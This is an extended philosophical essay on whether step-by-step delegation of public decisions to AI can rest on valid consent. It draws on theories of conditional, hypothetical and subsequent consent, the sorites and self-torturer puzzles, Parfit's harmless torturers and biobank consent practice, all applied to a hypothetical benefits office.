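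Ichikawa objects that this mixes up two duties. If the patient did mean to agree, there was consent from the beginning, and a doctor who fails to check is careless but doesn't operate without permission. On Dougherty's account, the doctor could create consent simply by investigating, while the patient does nothing further. Ichikawa seems right about this, but it makes little difference to what a benefits office should do. The office still has to ask what an old approval was for before relying on it for a new use.

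If a surgeon tells a patient that an operation sometimes damages a nerve and the patient goes ahead, the patient has accepted that risk. People usually have no grounds to complain about results that nobody could have foreseen, since otherwise no consent would ever be good enough. Results that someone could have foreseen but didn't mention are harder to judge. A supplier who knows that offices like this one lose their experienced staff within five years, and keeps quiet, can hardly say that the office consented to losing them. But if the supplier and the office are equally ignorant, it is harder to say that either has wronged the other.

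More importantly, the end state of a series isn't really a result of the first step in the way that nerve damage may be a result of an operation. After the benefits office let AI draft letters, other people made further decisions before AI heard appeals. A permission covers what it was for and perhaps the side effects, but not whatever somebody later decides to do next. So neither the team manager who approved the letters nor the head of claims has consented to the six-step office.

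People can also attach conditions to their consent, as in English cases about sex in which one person had insisted on a condom or on payment. *Conditional Consent* (Chadha, 2021), which was prompted by those cases, distinguishes two ways of attaching a condition. A person can limit the permission to certain acts. Or they can make the permission itself depend on the condition, so that if the condition fails they have permitted nothing.

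The difference would matter a great deal in the benefits office. Suppose the chief executive lets AI decide simple claims only. If the program decides a difficult one, that decision lacks permission, but its decisions on simple claims stand. Now suppose the legislature lets AI decide every claim on condition that a human hears the appeals. If somebody removes the human, all the program's decisions may lose their authority, including those nobody appealed against. If the legislature did set that condition, it could also drop it, and did so at the fifth step. But it may never have set one. The human appeal was part of the case for letting AI decide claims, but a reason for consenting is not the same as a condition on the consent. Legislators who would not have voted for the fourth step without human appeals should write that condition into the law.

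### Why permissions don't add up

Suppose that ten delegations each carry a 5 percent risk of some serious harm, and that the risks are independent. The chance of getting through all ten without harm is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Someone who accepts a 5 percent risk may well refuse a 40 percent one. So a person who agrees to one delegation, or to each of the ten considered alone, hasn't thereby agreed to all ten together.

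The total chance of harm depends on how the risks are related. If all ten have the same cause, such as a flaw in one AI model that every department uses, they happen together or not at all. The chance of any harm then stays at 5 percent, though the harm would be ten times as widespread. If no two can happen together, the chance is 50 percent. Knowing the exact risk of each step is therefore not enough to work out the total.

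A defender of step-by-step choice can reply that the benefits add up too. If one benefit is worth a 5 percent risk, ten equal benefits are worth the combined risk at least as well, so a person who only weighs gains against losses should accept all ten steps. This is correct if the benefits are equal, but later steps may bring less than earlier ones, and many people limit the total risk they will run, whatever the reward. They are also entitled to refuse even when the benefits outweigh the risks.

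Nozick's comparison with logic fails here because a valid argument preserves truth but not high probability. If ten independent premises are each 95 percent likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60 percent. People who approve a delegation usually judge only that it is probably harmless, so a long series of reasonable approvals can add up to a risk that is not reasonable to accept.

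In the benefits office, the risks are also spread among people who can't see all of them. If each of the six steps carried an independent 5 percent risk of serious harm to claimants, the total risk would be about 26 percent. The team manager, the head of claims, the chief executive and the minister each accepted one of these risks, and the legislature accepted two, a combined risk of just under 10 percent. Only the claimants bear all six risks, though they never accepted any of them. To keep the total at 5 percent, each step's risk would have to be below 0.9 percent, which no single approver had reason to require.

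Even without any risk, steps that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. A legislator might accept AI deciding claims if people hear the appeals, and accept AI hearing appeals if people decide the claims, without accepting AI doing both.

A good objection is that whoever approves the last step can see what the earlier ones have done. When the legislature let AI hear appeals, it knew that AI already decided the claims, so it chose the combination knowingly. That makes it responsible for more than one small change. But it chose the fifth arrangement over the fourth, which had a backlog and hungry claimants. Nobody put the original office to the vote. Consent to the final arrangement requires comparing it with the original, because a majority can prefer each arrangement to the one before and still prefer the first to the last.

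### Giving up the power to say no

If a government described the end state in full, including that people could never take their powers back, and everyone who voted was in favour, would their consent count?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that adults should be free to run their own lives, even badly, but that their consent could not justify selling themselves into slavery. He wrote that freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". We respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and people who sell themselves into slavery give up all later use of it.

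Nozick disagreed. He believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and that it would also let them bind themselves permanently never to do so. Other critics of Mill point out that people often limit their future freedom, as when soldiers enlist for years or monks take vows for life. If someone values what they would get for their liberty, such as money for a child's medical treatment, more than the liberty itself, it is not obvious why their choice to sell it should not be respected. Mill can reply that a soldier gives up only some freedom while a slave gives up all of it, but that difference alone doesn't explain why people should not be allowed to give up all of it.

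The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a more modest reason for refusing to enforce such contracts. Even if a fully voluntary sale is possible, courts can't reliably tell it from one made in desperation or confusion, and a mistake would be dreadful. This seems to be the strongest version of Mill's position, because it holds even if Nozick is right about the ideal case. It is stronger still when a whole society proposes to hand over its powers permanently, since nobody has practice judging whether a society understood what it was doing.

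Few delegations are anything like slavery. Mill's argument applies to extreme cases, where people permanently lose any realistic means of regaining influence, and not to a city that lets AI time its traffic lights. For the cases in between, the difference between lending and selling is more useful. *The Scope of Consent* explains that someone who consents keeps the right in question and makes a limited exception to it. If I lend you my camera, it's still mine and I can ask for it back, which I couldn't do if I had sold it to you. The imagined legislature lent its authority to the AI system. Once nobody is left who can decide a disability claim, the legislature can't in practice take that authority back, so the loan has become a sale that nobody agreed to.

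Dougherty's test doesn't fully cover this. Under its first part, consent continues unless the person has revoked it, so people who have lost the ability to revoke their consent will always pass that part. The condition has to be that they could have revoked it and didn't. English law on marriage shows why. For centuries, lawyers held that a wife consented to sex with her husband on her wedding day and could not withdraw that consent, so a husband could not be guilty of raping her. The courts abandoned this rule only in 1991. Hardly anyone would now describe what such a wife gave at her wedding as consent.

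Revocability can't be an absolute requirement, though, because that would rule out much of ordinary government. A parliament that closes a railway and sells the land may have been right to close it, even though the decision is very hard to undo. But it needs to keep the power to make the next decision, about railways or anything else. A handover that takes away that power is different in kind from one that only has lasting results.

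The case for permanence is also weaker for a society than for an individual, and Mill and Nozick would have nearly agreed on this. Nozick would let people sell themselves into slavery, but he added that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". A vote to give up human control permanently would bind those who voted against it and everyone born later, and even the most permissive theory of consent does not give a majority that power.

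### Consent that people would have given, or give later

An office that never asked its claimants might say that they would have agreed. Doctors rely on this reasoning when an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to live. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two objections to it. The first is that hypothetical consent is not consent at all, not even a weak kind. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that in other circumstances there would have been water. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the case for treatment. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that is already a good enough reason to treat her.

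Enoch believes that hypothetical consent can still matter, because people who want a say in their lives care about two things. They want what happens to them to fit their deepest commitments, a concern he calls non-alienation, and they want to be the ones who decide, which he calls sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can satisfy the first concern but not the second. A transfusion that a patient would have wanted fits her commitments, while one forced on a Jehovah's Witness does not, even though neither patient made the decision.

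In the benefits office, hypothetical consent would help with some claimants but not others. Claimants who think that a person in trouble should be able to explain it to another person can say that the system is alien to their values, while those who care only about getting the right money quickly can't. Both groups could still complain that nobody asked them. That complaint is about sovereignty, as is most of the worry about gradual disempowerment, so hypothetical consent is least useful where defenders of AI delegation would need it most. It is also harder to excuse here than with an unconscious patient, because claimants can answer.

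Nozick was stricter than Enoch. He allowed that an institution with an unjust past might still be acceptable if it could have arisen justly. But if that imagined just history involves everyone consenting to the institution, and some actual person would not, he counted the institution as unjust unless it could have arisen through another just history.

People might be able to put things right by consenting afterwards. Many philosophers say nobody can permit what has already happened, but Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that the idea makes sense once we stop confusing consent with gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still make him pay for the bag. For Chwang, consent depends on whether you mind, in the sense of keeping your right to complain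 or demand compensation. If you decide afterwards that you don't mind, you give up the same right you would have given up by agreeing in advance.

By this standard, even claimants who dislike the system have consented if they decide to let the matter drop. But people can waive only their own complaints, so even a thousand contented claimants can't waive the complaint of someone who lost a home because of a wrong decision, or of someone who died before anybody asked.

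Chwang generally tries to show that objections to later consent apply just as much to consent given in advance. Critics say, for example, that later consent depends on luck, because the person might be struck by lightning before giving it. Chwang answers that luck can also upset prior consent, as when somebody tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed. He lists mind control among the most serious objections, since whoever interferes with people could also make them approve of it later. Manufactured approval is worthless whether it comes before or after the interference, so in principle this objection also applies equally to both kinds of consent. In practice, it is a stronger objection to later consent when people are approving of a system that has advised them for twenty years, because the system has had ample opportunity to shape their opinion of it and fewer of them can remember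 how things worked before.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, argues that some consent is defective, meaning that it removes the main wrong but leaves a duty to explain, apologise or compensate. In one example, a parent sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the car. The parent doesn't want him to become a thief and silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo argues that the son is then not stealing, but he has still shown disrespect, because he neither knew nor cared whether he had permission. A benefits office whose claimants turn out not to mind its automation is in roughly the son's position. It may not have to bring back the caseworkers, but it owes the claimants an explanation of why it never asked.

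## Series of small steps with no clear place to stop

Anyone who says the benefits office went too far will be asked which step was wrong. With only six steps, they can point to one. But suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a day, all decided by people at first, and lets AI decide one more of them each day. After 1,000 days, AI decides all of them and nobody checks its work. People have lost control of the claims, but no single day seems to be the one on which they lost it.

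### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers call this a sorites series, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it appears to follow that a million grains don't make a heap. Philosophers usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997).

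For the office, let H(n) mean "people are still in charge when AI decides n of the 1,000 claims". The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. H(0).
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if H(n), then H(n + 1).
3. Therefore, H(1,000).

The first premise is true and the conclusion is false. The second is called the tolerance premise because, under it, "in charge" still applies after any small change.

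The argument works equally well in reverse. People aren't in charge when AI decides all 1,000 claims, and giving one claim back to a caseworker wouldn't put them in charge. Repeating that step 1,000 times leads to the conclusion that people weren't in charge even when AI decided no claims. So anyone who uses the heap to argue that delegation never takes away people's control must also accept an argument that they never had any.

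As Graff (1997) observes in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, it is commonly agreed that the tolerance premise must be rejected. But rejecting it doesn't by itself solve the paradox, because we still have to explain what is wrong with a premise that looks so plausible.

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think there is a sharp boundary but that we can't find it. On this view, people might be in charge when AI decides 411 claims but not when it decides 412. Even supporters of the view admit it is hard to believe. Williamson also argues that when our knowledge is inexact, we can know that a description applies only if it would still apply one small step further. If so, there is a point at which people are still in charge but can no longer know it, and an office that wants to be sure has to stop delegating before then.

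Supervaluationists think the boundary is missing because nobody has settled exactly what "in charge" means. We could define it precisely in many acceptable ways, for instance by requiring that people decide at least half the claims, or at least two-thirds. Each definition makes some claim the decisive one, so supervaluationists say it is true that there is a decisive claim, which makes the tolerance premise false. They also say it is not true of any particular claim that it is the decisive one, and critics find this combination strange.

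Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that H(n) is true to degree 1 − n/1,000. In the standard version of the theory, each statement "if H(n), then H(n + 1)" is then true to degree 0.999. The tolerance premise is almost true, which explains its appeal, but a thousand tiny shortfalls add up to a completely false conclusion. The theory's weak point is that nobody can say where such exact numbers come from.

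Contextualists think the standard shifts as people move along the series. Diana Raffman suggested that someone who judges the cases one by one will at some point switch their verdict, and then also change their mind about the cases just before. A supervisor who decides on day 600 that people are no longer in charge would now say the same of day 590, although on day 590 she thought they were still in charge. Critics reply that this describes psychology and doesn't resolve the logical paradox. But if Raffman is right about the psychology, people who wait for the moment they lose control will probably conclude, once they notice the loss, that the moment has already passed.

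All of these theories are compatible with the two ends of the series being different. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald. Setting a limit can also still be reasonable when there is no clear boundary. Having a limit isn't arbitrary, although the exact number is, since 299 claims would do as well as 300. The same is true of a voting age of 18.

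### The self-torturer

The heap is a puzzle about how to describe things. Someone could agree with all of this and still want the next step because it pays. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) turns the heap into a puzzle about choice. A man agrees to wear a device that runs an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he can stay where he is or move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never go back down. At the start of each week he can try out different settings for free, so he knows what the high ones feel like.

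Each week he can have $10,000 for a change that he won't notice. If he accepts every time, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device switched off. His preferences are circular, since he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. "Most of us are like him in one way or another", Quinn wrote, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives the example of a doughnut shop on the way to the train. No single doughnut makes any real difference to White's weight or health, however many came before it.

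Unlike the people in the benefits office, the self-torturer makes every decision himself, knows all the facts and bears the result. If he reaches setting 1,000, he has arguably consented to being there and may have no complaint against whoever paid him. But his thousand acceptances are not evidence that he wanted to end up there. This matters for arguments about AI because defenders of gradual change often reason that people who chose every step must prefer the outcome.

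Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare the self-torturer with a man who has amnesia. This man gets the same offers, but each time he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in the same agony, but none of his choices seems foolish. The self-torturer does seem foolish, apparently because he knew he was in a series. Public offices can easily come to resemble the man with amnesia. By the time the fourth step comes up, whoever approved the second may have left, and the successor takes the current arrangement as normal. The successor has a fair excuse for not seeing the series, but the office keeps records and so has a poor one.

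### How to stop

Quinn's own solution was that the man should pick a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. To find one, the philosopher Erik Carlson suggests comparing settings that are far apart. As White puts it, for a lower setting i and a higher setting j, the man should ask whether the extra pain at j is worth

$10,000 × (j − i)

If he looks only at every fiftieth setting, he may find that 300 is better than all the earlier ones he looked at, while 350 is clearly worse than one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300.

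The trouble comes when the self-torturer reaches 300 and can have another $10,000 for going to 301. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that, under the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, it is irrational to give up something you would prefer to get, all things considered. Quinn answered that a person should still follow a reasonable plan if it correctly anticipated all the facts. White objects that this answer is incomplete, because a man who drifted to 1,000 without ever making a plan has still gone wrong.

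White proposes instead that the man should move up only if the move could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one. This rule suits institutions, since few begin with a plan for how much they will eventually delegate. When the imagined legislature let AI hear appeals, it compared the new arrangement with a backlog. Under White's rule, it would also have had to consider whether, years earlier, it would have set out to build an office in which AI decides both claims and appeals.

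Tenenbaum and Raffman think the mistake lies in the whole pattern of choices and need not lie in any one of them. They describe a life without too much pain as a vague project, like writing a book. No particular hour of typing is necessary for the book, but an author who finds something better to do every hour will never write it. Similarly, no single turn of the dial ruins the man's life, but he is irrational if he never stops. He can therefore rationally refuse a payment that would be worth taking by itself. In another of their examples, Barry, whose back already hurts, is offered $100,000 to have a single injection that will make the pain unnoticeably worse. Barry can rationally take the money, because no series of injections follows.

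White finds this incomplete. Someone writing an article in an office near a leaking nuclear plant is doing what the project needs, but it would be absurd to stay there when they could work just as well at home. The theory has to explain when a project justifies giving up a benefit, and so far it doesn't. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects can't justify radical changes to the theory of rational choice if they are just another case of the sorites paradox. Philosophy, et cetera's *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people writing a book aim at a vague level of "good enough", when they could simply want the book to be better. Human control seems to fit both descriptions. More of it may be better up to a point, but people also need enough of it to undo a bad decision.

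The remaining solution is to deny that every turn of the dial is a good deal. An earlier post on Philosophy, et cetera (2016) points out that if a hundred small increases in pain are worse than a hundred payments are good, then the average increase is worse than the average payment is good. At least one turn must therefore be a bad deal, even if the man can't feel it. More generally, let V(n) be the overall value of stopping at setting n. The change from V(0) to V(1,000) is the sum of the changes at each turn, and a sum can't be negative unless at least one of its parts is. Philosophy, et cetera also notes that the early turns may be worthwhile, because money matters less to people as they get richer, and that this may make the later turns look better than they are.

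Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a test proposed by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next 96 percent of the time. He feels no difference on any single occasion, but the record is evidence that there is one. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the test wouldn't help with smoking if every cigarette carried the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each cigarette would then be as worthwhile as the last, so the standard theory would seem to permit always smoking or never smoking, but not smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting.

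The arithmetic is sound if every setting has a place on one consistent scale of value. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that ordinary preferences have such a scale. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* takes a middle position. It grants that every advance is better than staying put but argues that some advances still aren't what the man ought to choose. The disagreement matters less in practice, because all these philosophers want him to stop before 1,000, and he can't work out when by comparing each setting with the last, since neighbouring settings feel the same to him.

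### Many people, each doing very little

The self-torturer can at least stop the dial by himself. In 1966 the economist Alfred E. Kahn described outcomes that no individual can stop, a problem he called the "tyranny of small decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, is the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line in May 1959, to its passengers' dismay. They had chosen how to make each trip, but nobody had ever asked them whether Ithaca should have a train.

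People often mourn services that they wouldn't have paid to keep, so their dismay doesn't prove that closing the line was a mistake. Kahn claimed only that if a hundred customers each choose something and together bring about a large result, it is "not necessarily true" that they would have voted for that result. To find out, someone would have had to ask how much people would pay each year just to have a train available for the next snowstorm, which ticket sales don't measure.

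A telephone line staffed by people could disappear in the same way. Customers may prefer a chatbot for easy questions but still want a person when something goes badly wrong. Yet every easy question that goes to the chatbot makes the telephone line look less necessary. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* concludes that only a government can offer people the big decision, in this case whether to keep the line, though special interests or a lack of foresight often prevent it. That is too strong, since a company could offer customers this choice by selling a yearly subscription to human service. This wouldn't work for a government benefits office, because people can't subscribe to one.

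The travellers to Ithaca mostly harmed themselves, but in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a case in which the harm falls on other people. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer now makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old method.

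Parfit considered two explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer still causes great suffering, spread over a thousand people. Parfit believed this but preferred not to rely on it, because many people think that a lone torturer does nothing wrong by pressing the button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He was inclined to disagree with them, but the second explanation avoids the dispute. It says that the thousand torturers act wrongly because together they cause great suffering, and each of them knows it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment deals with such effects better than Parfit's approach does. It counts a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people as one expected death, however little the risk seems to matter to any of them.

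Parfit's condition about knowledge excuses many people who delegate to AI. A torturer knows what the other 999 are doing, but a manager who automates one team may not know how many others are doing the same or what the combined effect will be. The excuse gets weaker as the combined effects become better known.

Parfit's story about fishermen is a closer match for AI because it doesn't depend on effects too small to notice. Each fisherman who doesn't limit his catch gets more fish at first, but reduces the total catch by much more than he gains. The loss to each of the others is trivial, so he ignores it, and after a few seasons nobody can feed their children. Companies could create a similar problem if they stop hiring trainees because AI can do junior work. Each would save on wages but slightly shrink the pool of experienced people they all hope to hire from later.

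The fishermen suffer from what they do, whereas the torturers don't. Even if all the torturers consented to the new button, using it on the victims would be no more acceptable. In the benefits office, claimants bear most of the risk of the steps that officials approve. In this respect, the officials are closer to Parfit's torturers than to Quinn's man, however good their intentions.

### How well the puzzles fit delegation

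Many real handovers are distinct changes, unlike adding a grain of wheat to a heap. In the benefits office, AI began to hear appeals on a particular date, and whether a person hears them is a yes-or-no question. That gave the office a clear place to stop, and it could set a limit there without a theory of vagueness. The heap is more relevant to changes within a step. Once AI may decide "simple" claims, officials can stretch the meaning of "simple" a little each year. No single stretch need be decisive, but officials can still compare what counts as simple now with what counted at the start.

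Quinn's puzzle depends less on the steps being small than the paradox of the heap does. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that it works even if the man can slightly feel each increase, as long as the payment seems worth it. A legislature can face the same difficulty with a step as visible as abolishing human appeals, if clearing the backlog seems worth it.

The harms of delegation may also arrive late, as those of smoking do, whereas Quinn's man feels the current straight away and can try any setting in advance. No office can spend a week finding out what it is like to have had no experienced caseworkers for ten years. But late harms also allow a simpler explanation of what goes wrong, which doesn't involve a paradox. Officials may misjudge whether to delegate because they ignore harms that are ten years away.

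AI also changes over time, unlike the dial, so a limit that made sense for an unreliable system may be silly for a much better one. Quinn's solution allows people to revise a plan when they learn something new, and White's rule doesn't apply if circumstances have changed in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen. So when an office reaches its limit, it should check whether anything relevant has changed since it set the limit. A large, unexpected fall in errors could be a good reason to go further, but a backlog that everyone had predicted is a much weaker one.

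Quinn's puzzle largely depends on the rule that the man can never turn the dial down. Without that rule, he could turn it up until the pain bothered him, turn it back a little and keep most of the money. If people really can reverse a delegation, stopping too late does them much less harm, and they have less need to fix a limit in advance. The argument for a fixed limit is stronger where reversal is slow or the people who could do the work have gone.

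Finally, Quinn assumes that the highest setting is agony. We can't assume that a world in which AI makes most decisions would be similarly bad, and people such as Barnett think it could be a good one. If the man stopped at 300 and the remaining settings turned out to be painless, he would have given up $7 million for no benefit.

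## Informed consent when nobody knows the outcome

Unlike Quinn's man, who could try out the settings in advance, people who agree to a handover may not know what they are agreeing to. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they ask people to join studies whose results nobody knows yet.

### What people have to know before they agree

On the usual account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent requires that a doctor or researcher disclose the relevant facts and that the person understand them, be capable of deciding, and agree voluntarily. People who join a study may also withdraw at any point. One possible reason for this right is that even a volunteer would otherwise be under the researchers' arbitrary control.

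Nobody can disclose every fact, so the law has used three standards for what must be disclosed. The professional standard, which once dominated, requires whatever professionals in the field usually mention. The second requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the third requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant, given their own aims. Under the professional standard, an AI supplier might tell a benefits office only about prices and error rates. A reasonable legislator would also want to know whether the office could go back to human caseworkers.

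Disclosing information doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Many people in drug trials don't realise that they may get a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and won't necessarily treat them, so they tend to overestimate the benefits. Listing every serious risk can make the consent form too long to follow.

Ethicists generally still accept consent when facts are missing only because research is at an early stage. Otherwise nobody could agree to be the first to take a new drug. So unknown effects alone don't invalidate consent to AI either. But a drug trial starts with a few people, who bear most of the risk and can stop taking the drug. Claimants at the benefits office can't opt out, and the officials who approve each step bear little of the risk.

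How much is unknown also matters. People face a risk when they know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the chances, and ignorance when some of the outcomes haven't occurred to anyone. After a year's trial, the system's error rate on simple claims is a risk. Whether the supplier will raise its prices once the caseworkers have gone is uncertain. Ignorance is easier to illustrate from the past. People who bought refrigerators in the 1930s couldn't have accepted the danger to the ozone layer, because nobody knew of it until the 1970s. Van de Poel (2015) writes in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that people in clinical trials usually know at least the possible effects, whereas the risks of a new technology are sometimes completely unknown.

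### Asking donors about studies nobody has planned

When biobanks recruit people, nobody knows all the research that will follow. Between 2006 and 2010, half a million people aged 40 to 69 joined UK Biobank and agreed to let it use their medical records. About 15 years later, UK Biobank wanted to study their tissue, which hospitals had kept from biopsies and similar procedures. According to *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025), the regulator suggested that UK Biobank might have to ask all the participants for consent again. The original consent hadn't mentioned tissue, and about half the people in a survey didn't realise that their records might include any.

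Under specific consent, researchers describe a single study, the donor says yes or no, and the researchers must ask again before the next one. This gives donors the most control, but *Dynamic consent* (Bruns and Winkler, 2024) calls it unfeasible for biobanks, which share samples among many researchers for purposes nobody foresaw.

Under broad consent, a biobank donor agrees once to a kind of research, such as cancer research, and can withdraw later. An ethics committee checks that each use stays within the biobank's scope, and the biobank has to ask the donor again if a proposed study falls outside the agreed limits. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, which covers all future research.

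Dynamic consent is an attempt to make specific consent practical with software. Donors first agree to have their samples or data included. They then get regular information about new studies, usually online, and accept or reject each one.

Critics of broad consent object that nobody can be informed about studies that don't exist yet. *Dynamic Consent* reports that Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended a biobank called LifeGene because it thought the broad consent described the research inadequately. Bruns and Winkler answer that if broad consent can never be informed, biobanks would have to refuse it even from donors who want to give it. It would be odd to insist, out of respect for people's autonomy, that they read about studies they would rather leave to others. In one German study, most cancer patients preferred broad consent, and specific consent was the least popular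 option.

Bruns and Winkler also distinguish telling donors about each study from asking their permission for it. A biobank could keep broad consent, announce every new study and let anyone who objects leave. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* recommends much the same, but would also let donors withdraw from a single study. This answers most of the objection. A donor who gives broad consent doesn't know what the studies will be, but can know what kind of arrangement they are joining and who will make the later decisions.

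Thompson and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants. The participants supported the use of stored tissue and didn't want to be asked for consent again. They thought judging new studies was the biobank's job, and they saw their consent as the "opening act" of a continuing relationship. But Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that people who give their time unpaid to discuss a biobank probably trust it more than most participants do.

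People may not use the extra control that dynamic consent offers. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* cites the CHRIS study, in which only 22 of about 13,000 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018, typically within a few weeks of joining. The rest may have had stable preferences, or may never have looked at the settings again. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* reports limited and mixed evidence on whether such systems engage people. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* notes that they also depend on digital access and literacy, which would be a serious drawback for a benefits office.

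New Zealand's law on automated benefit decisions comes close to the broad consent that biobank donors give. But the ministry's own office-holders approve each use, whereas the ethics committee that approves research on donors' samples is supposed to be independent of the researchers. Claimants also lose an income if they leave the benefits system, which puts them in a much worse position than donors, who lose nothing by leaving a biobank.

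### When people also disagree about what it means

Some research raises moral doubts as well as factual ones. In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) discuss brain organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells. Hardly anyone thinks that today's organoids are conscious. If more complex ones were, scientists might not be able to tell, and people would still disagree about how much some forms of consciousness matter morally. Kataoka and colleagues call this "double uncertainty".

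Many of the 28 Dutch citizens interviewed in one study were willing to donate cells for organoid research, but some had moral objections once they considered that the organoids might be conscious. The study was small, but it suggests that people who trust a biobank with ordinary medical research may not have agreed to research that could create conscious organoids. Kataoka and colleagues therefore recommend asking donors about each organoid project specifically. They add that if organoids could suffer, the donor's permission wouldn't justify harming them, however well informed the donor was, because the donor wouldn't be the one harmed.

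Sawai, a co-author of that paper, extends the argument in the abstract of a seminar at Oxford's Ethox Centre. Sawai uses "double uncertainty" there to mean that nobody can foresee how researchers will use donated material or how those uses will matter morally. By the definitions above, much of this is ignorance. Sawai argues that even dynamic consent can't remove it, because it is part of working at the frontier of a science. Consent still shows that the donor is willing and helps to prevent coercion, but it can't justify the research on its own.

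Dynamic consent would help a little, since donors would decide later, when researchers know more. But researchers can tell donors only what they know themselves, and some moral questions will arise only after the study has begun. A donor who withdraws at that point can't undo what the researchers have already made.

The benefits office faces a milder version of the problem. When the legislature lets AI decide every claim, it doesn't know how a later government will use that power. People also disagree about how much a human hearing matters, a question that didn't arise when AI was drafting letters. Because the moral uncertainty grows as the office delegates more, an early approval is a poor guide to what people would accept later.

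### Institutions that make up for missing information

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), an article by Etye Steinberg in the journal Philosophy and Technology, applies the problem to AI services that people accept by agreeing to terms and conditions. Some AI systems can change how they work after users consent, so users can't know when they agree how the system will work later. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance. People are just as ignorant in some other situations where their consent seems valid. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being fully informed if the institutions around it protect people's autonomy.

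A patient, for example, may let a surgeon deal with whatever turns up during an operation, although neither of them knows what that will be. The patient's consent seems reasonable because the surgeon needs a licence, has professional duties and can be sued.

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, gives a reason to doubt that protecting autonomy is enough. On this view, a person can agree to something fully autonomously and still fail to consent because of ignorance or a false belief. The two positions may be closer than they look if the patient consents to the arrangement, which they can understand, and not to each thing the surgeon may do. But then the patient needs to know about the arrangement. A claimant who trusts the benefits office because she wrongly thinks that a person hears appeals is mistaken about the part of the arrangement that was supposed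 to make up for her ignorance.

Sawai lists three things that institutions should provide when consent can't do the work alone:

- **Oversight.** Until the fifth step, the people who hear appeals at the benefits office can catch bad decisions. After it, AI checks AI, so the office fails this condition unless an outside body employs people who can still judge a claim.
- **Criteria that someone can defend in public.** The office meets this condition while people write the eligibility rules. After the sixth step it could still publish them, but a minister who hasn't read the rules can't defend them.
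- **A share in governance for the people affected.** The office never gives claimants one. A claimants' panel would go some way towards this, especially if it could delay or block a step.

With all three, the office would be far more trustworthy, but the claimants' consent might still not be valid, because institutions can make up for what people don't know but not for the lack of a choice. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* argues that if a welfare service introduces AI and keeps no alternative running, consent is "de facto meaningless". The only decision left to consent to is then the collective one to automate.

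### Treating a new technology as an experiment

Van de Poel's framework is about collective decisions of this kind. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A technology can be experimental in only some respects. For example, people have run nuclear power stations for decades but have very little experience of storing waste that must be safely contained for up to 10,000 years.

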